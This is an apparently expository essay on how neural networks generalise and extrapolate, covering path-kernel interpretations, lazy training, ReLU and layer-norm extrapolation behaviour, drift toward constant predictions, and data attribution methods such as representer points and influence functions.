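Morel (2026), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, a set of lecture slides, presents Domingos's formula as an explicit answer to how a network relates a new input to its training inputs. The slides are more an extension of Domingos than an attack, but they do list what the formula misses: finite steps, the curvature of the loss and the randomness of batches. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, work out the leading corrections. For plain gradient descent the correction is

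−(η/2N) Σ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(xᵢ) dt

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This looks like a second kernel, and they call it one. In the strict sense, though, a kernel can't give an input a negative similarity to itself, and this expression can do so wherever the loss curves downwards. Random batches add another term, which combines the curvature of the output at the query with the spread of the batch gradients.

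A particular trained network also differs from the expected one. Morel bounds that difference, but for fixed constants the bound grows exponentially with training time. Morel thinks the corrections refine the formula and preserve its structure. That seems fair as mathematics, but the corrections don't make the formula any easier to use on an actual network.

### When the kernel stays fixed

These complications mostly disappear in lazy training, where the tangent kernel hardly changes. We can then take the kernel out of the integral, and each example's coefficient becomes −∫ ℓ′ᵢ dt / N, which is the same for every query. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) proves that, for squared error, gradient descent with a fixed kernel, started from zero, ends at the kernel regression solution. Results about kernel regression then apply to the network.

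Very wide networks train lazily if their random starting parameters have a suitable scale. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, describe the reason for a network with one hidden layer. When the layer has a huge number of neurons, gradient descent can fit the data by changing each neuron's incoming weights by a tiny amount, so those weights could just as well have stayed at their random starting values. In the limit of infinite width, the tangent kernel doesn't move at all, and the network's output is a linear function of its parameters:

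f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The fixed kernel in this limit is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018.

How close a finite network comes to this limit depends on how long it trains. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the average squared gap between a network trained by stochastic gradient descent and the corresponding infinite-width kernel method. Up to a constant, the gap is at most

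Cᴸd(ηT)⁵ log²(m)/m + η log T

where m is the width, L the depth, d the input dimension, T the number of steps, and C depends on the activation function. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the first part by 32, so the width has to grow more than 32-fold to make up for it. Width doesn't reduce the second part at all. The gap is also an average over the data distribution, so the bound allows the two to differ a lot on inputs that distribution rarely or never produces.

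A narrow network can also be lazy. The four-parameter network is an example if u₁ and u₂ start at 10 and v₁ and v₂ start at 0. Its output is then zero at first, and the kernel's weights are (100, 100). To fit y = x₁, the network only has to raise v₁ to about 0.1, which moves the kernel's weights to (100.02, 100). The network again learns f = x₁, but its kernel still weights the two inputs almost equally. Kernel regression on the single example (1, 1) with this kernel gives 0.0003 at (3, −3), where the earlier trained kernel gave 2.95.

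Feature learning is training in which the tangent kernel changes and comes to reflect the task. With all four training examples, both starts lead to the same function, but with less data they can lead to different ones. Suppose the only training example is (2, 1), with y = 2. The lazy start gives 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, and the start at 0.1 gives 0.95x₁ + 0.10x₂. Both fit the example, but at (0, 10), where the target y = x₁ is 0, the lazy network outputs 4.0 and the other outputs 0.98. Feature learning helps here because the target uses only one coordinate, but the lazy network would have been exactly right if the target had been 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂.

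Most networks in practical use seem to be in the feature-learning regime. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that state-of-the-art networks consistently outperform the fixed kernels of their random initialisations by substantial margins. Their own plots show the tangent kernel becoming more organised by class during training. So practical networks tend to leave the regime in which it is most useful to describe a network as a kernel machine.

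### When gradient descent is no stronger than random features

Lazy training amounts to fitting a weighted sum of random features, which are chosen at random before any data is seen and never adjusted. Feature learning can beat this, but Karchmer and Malach show that its advantage depends on the input distribution.

Their theorem applies to a class of target functions that output +1 or −1, when some model with p parameters can learn any of them in T steps of random-batch gradient descent on every input distribution. For any rule for drawing a target at random from the class, there is a way of generating random features such that, with probability 99/100, a weighted sum of them approximates the target well. The number of features needed is at most polynomial in Tp/c, where c is the precision of the gradients. So if gradient descent can learn a class without relying on the input distribution,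 most functions in the class were already fairly simple in terms of random features.

The theorem shows only that a weighted sum of random features exists, not that the trained network is itself such a sum. The features in the sum may be unrelated to the network's own.

The standard contrast case is parity, which is whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. This rule is hard for networks to learn. Random features are very inefficient at representing a typical parity, so gradient descent can't learn parities efficiently on some distributions. But parities become much easier for it to learn when the bits are biased towards 0 or 1 instead of evenly split.

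In this theorem the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so it isn't a result about extrapolation. But it ties the benefit of learned features to properties of the training inputs, and those properties may not hold for inputs from a different distribution.

### Does the formula make a network interpretable?

Domingos says that the kernel view "greatly ameliorates" the lack of interpretability of deep networks because their weights are a superposition of training examples. The identity behind this claim is correct. Integrating gradient flow shows that the final parameters equal the initial ones minus (1/N) Σ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) dt, so each training example contributes one term to the sum.

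In the four-parameter network, u₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.998 by t = 5. The four training examples account for 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.22 of that rise. These shares are exact, but they are nearly equal, and we learn very little from them about what the network does. We understand u₁ because we can see in the formula for f that it multiplies x₁, but nobody can work out what a parameter does by reading the formula for a network with a billion parameters.

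The formula doesn't help with prediction either. Computing the output at a new input requires the tangent kernel between that input and every training example at every stage of training. Anyone who can compute all this could run the finished network once instead. The formula accounts for the whole output, but the network's opacity remains in the kernel.

Domingos also concludes that the result explains why networks can fail quickly as inputs move away from the training data, since kernel methods are known to do this in high dimensions. Kernels that fade with distance, like the Gaussian, do fail this way, but the linear kernel does not. Domingos even lists as an advantage of path kernels that inputs far apart can still be similar, like the peaks of a sine wave. So the fact that a network is a kernel machine gives no reason to expect it to be brittle or robust until we know the kernel.

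Another conclusion is that deep networks don't discover new representations of the data, because gradient descent only selects from the gradients of a predefined function. This describes the four-parameter network well, since its only features are multiples of x₁ and x₂ and training picks out x₁. It fits deeper networks less well. If a network computes v·σ(ux), for some nonlinear function σ, its gradient with respect to v is σ(ux), and the shape of that feature changes whenever training changes u. This could still be called selection from a fixed family, but the family is so large that the description rules out very little.

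Kernel machines can generalise even when they fit their training data exactly, though Domingos's abstract describes them as a method that "simply memorizes the data". Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, trained ordinary kernel machines, with fixed kernels, until they fit their training data exactly or almost exactly. These machines did very well on test data from six real-world datasets, even when many of the training labels were corrupted. This ability is therefore not unique to deep networks, and it doesn't require feature learning.

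Belkin and colleagues also compared the Gaussian kernel with the less smooth Laplacian kernel. The Laplacian fit random labels in far fewer passes over the data, yet the two kernels generalised similarly. They took this as a sign that generalisation comes from the kernel and not from the optimisation. In a network that learns features, though, the optimisation also determines the kernel, so their effects are much harder to separate.

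The tangent kernel can at least help diagnose failures once the new inputs are available. Morel shows a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 whose gradients group those digits neatly, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 don't form distinct groups. Another network, trained on handwritten digits, classified 77 of 100 printed digits correctly and classified four of the ten sixes as fives.

Guo and colleagues back this up with a theorem that the error remaining after training lies almost entirely in directions the final kernel can't fit. In their proof, they measure both the training loss and the remaining error as averages over the whole data distribution, so the result doesn't cover the effect of limited training examples or what happens outside the distribution's support.

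Courtois and colleagues come closest to testing whether the kernel view explains extrapolation. They trained an image network to fill in outlines of connected shapes, using 10,000 examples. A simple rule solves this task by scanning each row and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every border pixel. The network's output overlapped the correct one by 99.8 per cent, but the overlap fell to 51 per cent on a much more intricate shape. They take this to show that a network only interpolates between examples it has seen, which they read as support for Domingos.

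Their own one-dimensional version of the task makes that reading doubtful. A small network with a suitable structure, trained on sequences with 10 border points, had an error of 10⁻⁷ on sequences with 20, which lie outside the support of its training data. When they enlarged one of its filters, training no longer found the rule. Domingos's argument doesn't distinguish the network that found the rule from the ones that didn't.

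Courtois and colleagues also tried to work out directly from a network's kernel how it solved a task. The network trained on 1,024 binary sequences of length 64, each containing exactly two ones, to classify whether the sequence's midpoint lay between the ones. Kernel similarity was highest for sequences that shared the position of exactly one of their ones. Beyond that, the researchers found it very hard to tell from the similarities how the network separated the classes.

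A two-dimensional map of the gradients was more helpful. It separated inputs with both ones to the left of the midpoint, inputs with both to the right, and inputs with one on each side. Some separation was bound to appear, because the gradients of a network with a linear last layer include that layer's inputs, from which the network computes its answer. The map suggested that the network had learned the right rule, but didn't prove it. A test on all 2,016 possible inputs settled the question, because the network got every one right.

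## How networks behave far from their training data

A network's extrapolation depends on its kernel, which for a real network is usually too complicated to picture. For common types of network, though, the architecture alone determines much of the behaviour far from the training data. Some networks' outputs continue in a straight line indefinitely, while others level off. Image classifiers often drift towards a single default answer as their inputs become less like the training data.

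### Linear regions

A hidden unit in a ReLU network computes max(0, w·x + b), where w and b are parameters. It outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. In a network with one hidden layer, the units' boundaries divide the input space into regions. The same units are active throughout a region, so the output there is a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Deeper networks also divide the input space into finitely many such regions, but the units' boundaries can bend.

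Since there are finitely many regions, some must extend infinitely far. An input that moves away along a straight line eventually crosses its last boundary, and from then on the output follows one affine function.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with small networks trained to learn x² between −3 and 3. Each network has 12 ReLU units, so it can have at most 12 breakpoints, where its slope changes. With 5 evenly spaced training examples, the trained network had 10 breakpoints and an error of 0.399. With 150 examples, it had 12 breakpoints and an error of 0.052. The extra data mainly moved the breakpoints to better places. More units would reduce the error further by allowing shorter straight pieces. A line joining two points on x² whose x-values differ by h is off by at most h²/4 between them, so halving the length of each piece quarters the maximum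 error.

None of this helps outside the training range. If the last piece follows the tangent to x² at x = 3, the network continues as 6x − 9. Its error is then (x − 3)², which is 0.01 at x = 3.1, 9 at x = 6 and 9,409 at x = 100.

Smooth activation functions can have the same effect. GELU, a rounded version of ReLU common in language models, is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. A GELU network usually doesn't level off on either side, because some of its units are nearly linear for large positive x and others for large negative x. When Rocha and colleagues trained one on x², it returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where the target is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out in both directions, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

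When a classifier's scores grow linearly with distance, its confidence usually grows too. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the gaps between them, and the gap between the top two usually widens as the scores grow. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of 0.5 at distance 1, and the gap grows in proportion to distance. The network then gives its preferred class a probability of 62 per cent at distance 1, 99.3 per cent at distance 10 and 99.995 per cent at distance 20, although it has no more evidence at 20 than at 1. Rocha and colleagues credit Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf with the general result that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. The exceptions are directions in which the leading scores grow at the same rate.

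### How soon the output becomes linear

The number of regions tells us that the output becomes linear eventually, but not whether this happens just past the training data or a million units away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a rate for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared error in the infinitely wide, lazy limit, where the tangent kernel stays fixed. Choose any direction v and move outwards along it, so that the input is tv for larger and larger t. Then for any h > 0,

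f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and on the training data. The measured slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of the order of 1/ε.

Rewriting a single unit shows why: max(0, t w·v + b) = t max(0, w·v + b/t). The b/t term shrinks as t grows, and without it the unit is exactly linear along the ray. A finite network is linear beyond its last breakpoint on each ray, but an infinitely wide one always has some units with w·v close to zero, which can switch on or off arbitrarily far out, so its slope approaches a limit without becoming constant.

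Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary finite networks outside the training range. The R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was always above 0.99 across different depths, widths and training settings. This is weaker evidence of linearity if the range is short, since even a straight line fitted to x² between 3 and 6 has an R² of 0.993.

The failures they report are more convincing. Their networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines or sums of square roots. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is nonlinear but straight along every ray from the origin, as the theorem requires.

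Changing the activation function changes which targets a network can extrapolate. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated quadratic targets well, but one with three hidden layers did not. Three layers of squaring produce polynomials of up to degree 8, and an unwanted x⁸ term dominates at large x, even if its coefficient is small. Networks of tanh units extrapolated tanh if the training range was wide enough to include its flat parts.

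### Learning a linear rule

Even when the target is linear, a ReLU network learns it everywhere only if the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues show that in d dimensions, an infinitely wide network learns a target of the form β·x exactly, at every distance, if the training inputs include d mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites. That takes 2d examples, whereas an ordinary linear model would need only d.

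The opposites are necessary because the network can have different slopes on the two sides of the origin. In one dimension, a ReLU network without constant terms consists of one straight line to the left of zero and another to the right. The training points at −1 and 1 in the two-point example fix both lines, so the network outputs 5 at x = 5. If the training points were (1, 1) and (2, 2) instead, the output at 5 would still be 5, but the data would not determine the left line. An infinitely wide network would then output 0 on average at x = −5, where the linear rule gives −5.

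For randomly drawn data, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows if the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin. Even a tiny box around the origin satisfies this condition, but a huge box off to one side doesn't. The network may therefore be right a thousand times farther out than any training example, yet wrong nearby in a direction the examples missed. In the experiments, errors were much larger when one coordinate was held constant in training, or when some coordinates were always negative.

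Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If every camel in a photograph collection stands in a desert, the collection lacks some combinations of features, and therefore some directions. The condition is hard to meet in high dimensions, and the theorem doesn't establish how many examples would be enough.

Linear targets matter even for nonlinear tasks, because an engineer can build the nonlinear part into the architecture and leave only a linear part to be learned. Graph neural networks, which update each node of a graph using its neighbours, make this fairly natural. For example, the shortest distance to a node is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. If the network takes the minimum by design, the learned part only has to add two numbers.

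Xu and colleagues tested this idea on finding shortest paths, finding the largest number of connections any node has, and predicting how bodies move under gravity. With suitable architectures, inputs and training data, the networks predicted well on graphs with sizes and structures not seen in training. But someone had to choose the right nonlinearity, which takes knowledge of the task or a long search.

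### Bounding the output with a layer norm

Layer normalisation, or layer norm, subtracts the mean from the values in one layer of a network and divides the results by the values' standard deviation. Doubling all the values therefore leaves the result unchanged, so a very large input does not produce very large values in later layers.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study how layer norm affects extrapolation in infinitely wide, fully connected networks. Without a layer norm, there is a finite training set for which the expected output of a ReLU network, averaged over random starting parameters, is unbounded. Their proof uses a fairly ordinary training set, with inputs that are all at less than a right angle to one another and at least one nonzero label. With a single layer norm anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded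 for every training set.

The bound follows from the kernel formula. Write Θ for the tangent kernel, and K for the table of its values among the n training inputs. A layer norm keeps Θ(x, x) below some constant C at every x. The expected output is the kernel regression function f(x) = Θ(x, X)K⁻¹y, whose squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x)| ≤ √(yᵀK⁻¹y) · √Θ(x, x)

The first factor is at most the length of y divided by √λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, and the length of y is at most √n times the largest label. Therefore

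|f(x)| ≤ max|y| · √(nC/λ_min)

Ziomek and colleagues give a different constant, n√(C max|y|/λ_min), which can't be right because doubling every label doubles the output of kernel regression but multiplies their constant by only √2. For example, suppose the layer norm comes directly after the first linear layer, so that Θ(x, x) equals C everywhere, and the network is trained on a single example with label 4. Then λ_min = C and their bound is 2, but the expected output at that example is 4, which is exactly what the corrected bound gives. The error comes from misplaced square roots in the last steps of the proof, and it doesn't affect the main conclusion that a finite bound exists.

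The two-point example shows what the bound means in practice. Take an infinitely wide network with a linear layer, a layer norm and a linear output layer without a constant term. If the constants in the first layer start out on the same scale as its weights, the kernel is proportional to

(xx′ + 1) / √((x² + 1)(x′² + 1))

and fitting the two points gives f(x) = √2 x/√(x² + 1). The expected output is 1 at x = 1, as it should be, and 1.39 at x = 5. It approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 but never reaches it. The bound for this example is also √2, so it can't be improved in general.

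The bound can still be far too loose to be useful on a real dataset, because two nearly identical training inputs make λ_min tiny. With 10,000 examples and λ_min equal to C/100, the bound is 1,000 times the largest label.

A bounded output can also be wrong. If the rule behind the two points is y = x, the network with the layer norm is off by 3.61 at x = 5, while the ReLU network without constant terms is exactly right. Ziomek and colleagues make the same point and don't claim that layer norm solves extrapolation.

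Layer norm did help in their test on proteins. They trained networks to predict a measure of structural similarity from nine physical and chemical features, using only proteins below a certain surface area, and tested them on larger ones. The networks with a layer norm had an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for a network without one. On proteins of the sizes used in training, the difference was small (about 0.60 and 0.58).

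Boundedness probably isn't the whole explanation. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, also has bounded output in its usual form, because each tree's output is constant beyond its last split, yet it scored only 0.27 on the larger proteins.

The guarantee depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues prove this by inserting extra layers, including a layer norm, into an ordinary network. One inserted layer adds two huge constants of opposite sign, proportional to 1/ε, to the values passing through. The constants dominate the standard deviation, so the layer norm divides by nearly the same number for every training input. The next layer multiplies by that number, so the network behaves on the training data almost as if the layer norm weren't there.

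For any fixed ε, the output still plateaus once the input is comparable in size to the constants, but the plateau gets higher as ε shrinks. So no single bound covers every network that has a layer norm and fits the data. The bound holds for wide networks because gradient descent from a random start finds the function with the smallest norm, and that function doesn't use the trick.

### Drift towards the best constant

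On high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, a network's predictions often approach a predictable constant far from the training data, rather than growing or levelling off at an arbitrary value. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained on eight datasets of images and product reviews, with three loss functions, and tested them on OOD data such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by other customers. The further the test data were from the training data, the closer the predictions came, on average, to one constant answer, which was roughly the best answer for a model that had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, and for squared error it is the average label.

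To measure how far a test set was from the training data, Kang and colleagues trained a simple model to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 means it couldn't, and 1 means it always could. They compared averages over whole datasets, so predictions can move towards the constant on average while some remain confidently wrong. In the review dataset, they kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. That choice may exaggerate the effect, because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

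A layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues argue that, after training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, mostly those that the training features occupy. Features from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they come out smaller. The effect builds up in later layers until the biases determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if the features at a late layer were all zero, the result was close to the best constant.

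They support this with theorems about deep ReLU networks for two-class problems. When these networks are sufficiently deep and wide, gradient descent with very small steps leads to weight matrices that each pass on little more than a single direction. Features with little component along that direction at any layer produce a small final output. It is a hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs produce such features, though it fits the measurements. If the last layer has a bias, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (each +1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the best constant prediction only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

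The pattern does not hold for adversarial examples. Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to make a classifier fail. The altered images were further from the training data than ordinary test images, but the classifier's predictions moved away from the best constant prediction. The features were larger than normal at every layer, perhaps because the alterations align the features with the weights.

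The pattern also failed in a case where nobody was trying to fool the model. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages when the images were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both changes degrade the image, and it would have been hard to predict which would cause drift and which a confident mistake.

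Where a network's outputs do drift toward a constant, an engineer can make use of this by choosing the constant. Suppose a system earns 1 point for labelling an image correctly, loses 4 for labelling it wrongly, and gets 0 if it abstains. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class earns −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict these rewards, and the networks abstained more often as the images became less like the training data. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

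### Why the same network can do both

Growth and drift are compatible because they involve different changes to the input. The theorem about rays applies to inputs scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an input contains while its size stayed within the usual range, and their theorems assume inputs of length at most 1.

Even a linear function can stay near the average label on some unfamiliar inputs and move far from it on others. Let u be a vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions, and suppose the training inputs are u and −u, with labels 13 and −7. The function f(x) = 3 + 10 u·x fits both, and the average label is 3. An input of length 1 in a random direction is almost perpendicular to u, with u·x typically around 0.1 in size, so the output is usually within about 1 of the average label. If we stretch the same input to length 100, the output is typically about 100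 away from the average label.

Adversarial perturbations are an exception here too. Adding a random vector of length 0.5 to an input typically changes the output by about 0.5, because random noise almost always has only a small component along u. An adversary who looks for u can add 0.5u and change the output by 5.

The behaviour to expect therefore depends partly on the kind of input. Each pixel in a photograph has a maximum brightness, so an unfamiliar photograph usually has unfamiliar content rather than extreme pixel values. A price or a protein's surface area can go well beyond anything in the training data, so behaviour along rays matters much more for those inputs.

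Ziomek and colleagues offer a related explanation for wide networks. In very high dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the kind of training set used in their proof of unbounded growth is unlikely to arise by chance. The kernel is also nearly constant until inputs become quite large, and most of the space of moderately sized inputs already lies outside the training distribution.

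Rocha and colleagues instead attribute the difference mainly to components that keep values within limits, such as layer norms and softmax outputs. That can't be a complete explanation, because Kang and colleagues also found shrinking features in networks without any normalisation. And a softmax output can approach certainty while staying between 0 and 1, as in the result of Hein and colleagues, so a limit on the output doesn't explain why the predictions approach the average.

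### Does extrapolation require the right mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the x² experiment and others like it. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes with a representation "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data, meaning that the representation's parts and operations correspond to the mechanism's, so the two agree on every input by construction. For example, a formula that squares its input meets this condition, but a ReLU network fitted to samples of x² doesn't, however accurate it is between −3 and 3.

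They add that the data must also be sufficient to identify the right member of the class. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but if the training data cover only three of them, it cannot learn the other 47. The absolute value |x| is easier because it has only one corner. Once the training range includes that corner, a ReLU network can be almost exactly right at any distance from the training data.

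Their most elaborate experiment uses the target sin(x² + y²), whose ripples get closer together farther from the origin. The 1,200 training points lie between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the test points between 2.2 and 4. A group of six neural networks had an error above 4 on the test points, although the target always stays between −1 and 1. A program that searched through formulas recovered the target exactly.

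The target repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π. For 56.3 per cent of the distant test points, shifting x² + y² by a multiple of 2π gives a value inside the training range, so the data and the period together determine the answer. On those points, the recovered formula was correct to about 16 decimal places.

The points whose answers the period determined were, on average, farther from the training data than those whose answers it didn't determine. A warning system based on distance would therefore flag the answerable points as riskier. This is a good argument against using distance to measure what can be known.

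However, the number depends on the choice to count only the points that the period alone determines. The full formula also gives an answer at the other 43.7 per cent. The search program was also given the sine function as a building block, which is a large part of the answer. When Rocha and colleagues removed it, the program returned a wrong formula that still beat its competitors by a clear margin. The only sign of the error was a poor fit to the training data, which would be harder to recognise with noisy measurements.

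If generalising means being accurate enough to be useful, the word "only" is too strong, because a model can generalise without capturing the whole mechanism. Continuing x² as a straight line from x = 3 gives an error of 0.01 at x = 3.1. Adcock and colleagues' guarantee for smooth targets also covers fitted approximations beyond the training region. An incomplete model can even stay accurate far from the data. If the target is x + 0.01 sin x, the line f(x) = x leaves out the sine term but is never wrong by more than 0.01, even a billion units away.

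Rocha and colleagues give counterexamples of their own. They note that a network of saturating units stays close to a target that also saturates, even if the network has learned nothing about that region. They also discuss GraIL, which predicts missing links in networks of facts. It works on entities it never saw in training, but it scores candidate links with a fitted approximation. They concede that GraIL generalises, describing its generalisation as "empirical and graded".

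They answer that the criterion concerns what a model computes, not how well it scores. To refute their claim, they say, a fitted system would have to show exact agreement under a shift chosen by an adversary. But then "generalises" means "is exactly right everywhere". The claim becomes close to a tautology, that a model is exact by construction only if its construction is exact, and it is hard to see what experiment could count against it.

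A more modest part of their argument is easier to use. For each quantity a model outputs, they suggest checking whether a fitted component lies on the path from the input, because the output inherits the limits of any such component. In one test, they built networks to predict 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. The networks calculate r exactly and then learn a function of it, so the input's angle never reaches the fitted part. The error at unseen angles was 0.046, about the same as on familiar data (0.049), and this success could have been predicted from a diagram of the network before training. At unseen distances, where the fitted part has to extrapolate, the error was 4.88, about twice that of ordinary networks (2.42).

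The ordinary networks in that test gave almost no warning of their errors. A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several networks from different random starts and see whether they disagree. At the unseen distances, their disagreement was only 9 per cent as large as their error, because their predictions all continued in similar straight lines.

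## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

A network's outputs may not reveal that it extrapolates badly, even to someone who compares several copies of it, but an inspector can also look at the training data. The output of a kernel machine is a sum with one term per training example, so sorting the terms by size shows which examples contribute most to a prediction. If a model labels a lung scan as cancerous and the largest terms all come from scans made on one hospital's scanner, the inspector has reason to suspect that the model is responding to the scanner.

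Data attribution methods produce lists like this for neural networks, but they don't all measure the same thing. The differences appear even with only two training examples.

### A contribution is not the effect of removal

In the two-point example with the Gaussian kernel, the left example has a weight of −1.157 and the right one +1.157. At x = 0.5 the similarities are 0.325 and 0.882, so the left example contributes −0.375 and the right one +1.021, which gives an output of 0.645. If we delete the left example and refit, the output is 0.882, whereas removing its contribution without refitting would give 1.021.

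This happens because deleting the left example also changes the right example's weight. With both examples present, that weight must exceed 1 to offset the left example's contribution of −0.157 at x = 1. With only the right example, the weight is exactly 1. Deleting the left example therefore doesn't change the prediction at x = 1, since the function passes through the right example either way.

We can divide the output, k(x, X) K⁻¹ y, exactly into either a weighted sum of similarities or a weighted sum of labels. In the second sum, each term is the amount by which the output would change if we set that term's label to zero.

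| At x = 0.5 | Right example | Left example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the sum of similarities | +1.021 | −0.375 | 0.645 |
| Effect of the label (compared with a label of 0) | +0.854 | −0.209 | 0.645 |
| Effect of the example's presence (compared with deleting it) | +0.970 | −0.237 | 0.733 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The effects of presence don't add up to the output, and they can be badly misleading when the data is redundant, as in large training sets, which contain many near-duplicates. If the training set contained the right example twice, deleting either copy would change nothing, but deleting both would lower the output by 0.970.

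### Representer points

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. It computes the class scores by multiplying the features h(x) from the layer before by a weight matrix W. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use this to write the scores as an exact sum over training examples. They assume that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖², and that it has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Setting the gradient with respect to W to zero and solving for W gives

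scores(x) = Σ αᵢ h(xᵢ)·h(x), where αᵢ = −(1/2λN) ∂ℓᵢ/∂scores(xᵢ)

Here αᵢ has one entry per class and, unlike the path kernel's coefficients, is the same for every query. A training example with a positive term for a class raises that class's score, and one with a negative term lowers it. Yeh and colleagues call these examples excitatory and inhibitory.

Most trained networks don't meet both conditions, so Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer to imitate the original network's outputs. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, retraining took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals.

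Yeh and colleagues' best example is a classifier of animal photographs that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Each of the four showed an antelope beside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. The researchers conclude that these labels taught the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears with something larger.

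That diagnosis is plausible, but the method itself produces part of the pattern. With cross-entropy loss, an example's weight for a class is proportional to the target probability minus the predicted one. An image labelled "zebra" therefore has a negative weight for "antelope" whatever it shows, and the most inhibitory images will tend to be similar-looking images of other classes. A stronger test would be to relabel the four images, retrain, and count the misclassified antelopes again.

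The method is also limited to the last layer, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. The training images shaped the features h as well, and the sum doesn't trace that part of their effect. This matters for extrapolation because the earlier layers determine which training images an unfamiliar image resembles.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics and estimate the effect of deleting a training example without having to retrain the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

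Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over N examples, so the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now increase the weight on example i by a small amount ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss plus ε∇ℓᵢ must be zero, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. If the parameters move by a small step Δw, the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔw, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. So HΔw + ε∇ℓᵢ = 0, which gives Δw = −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the output at x changes by approximately

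(1/N) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Since ∇ℓᵢ = ℓ′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), this is the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ with H⁻¹ inserted between the two gradients, multiplied by ℓ′ᵢ/N. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many of them, H is large in that direction and H⁻¹ shrinks that direction's contribution to the estimate.

Koh and Liang use a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s to show that this correction is important. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. When H⁻¹ is included, many of these training images turn out to make the prediction worse.

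With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming it by using only products of H with vectors, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. They solve for H⁻¹∇f(x) once per query, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient. They use the loss at the test point in place of f.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared influence estimates with actual retraining for the 500 most influential examples in a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and the two matched closely. The test on a small convolutional network removed each example and continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again, so it covers only solutions close to the original one.

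The derivation requires a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, but a deep network's loss is not convex and often has directions of zero or negative curvature. Adding a constant to the diagonal of H is a standard repair, but it is equivalent to penalising movement away from the current parameters, so the estimate no longer describes training from scratch. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites Bae and colleagues for the finding that such repairs change what is being estimated. The effect of a small adjustment may even be more relevant to someone inspecting one finished network, in which case agreement with full retraining is the wrong test of the estimate.

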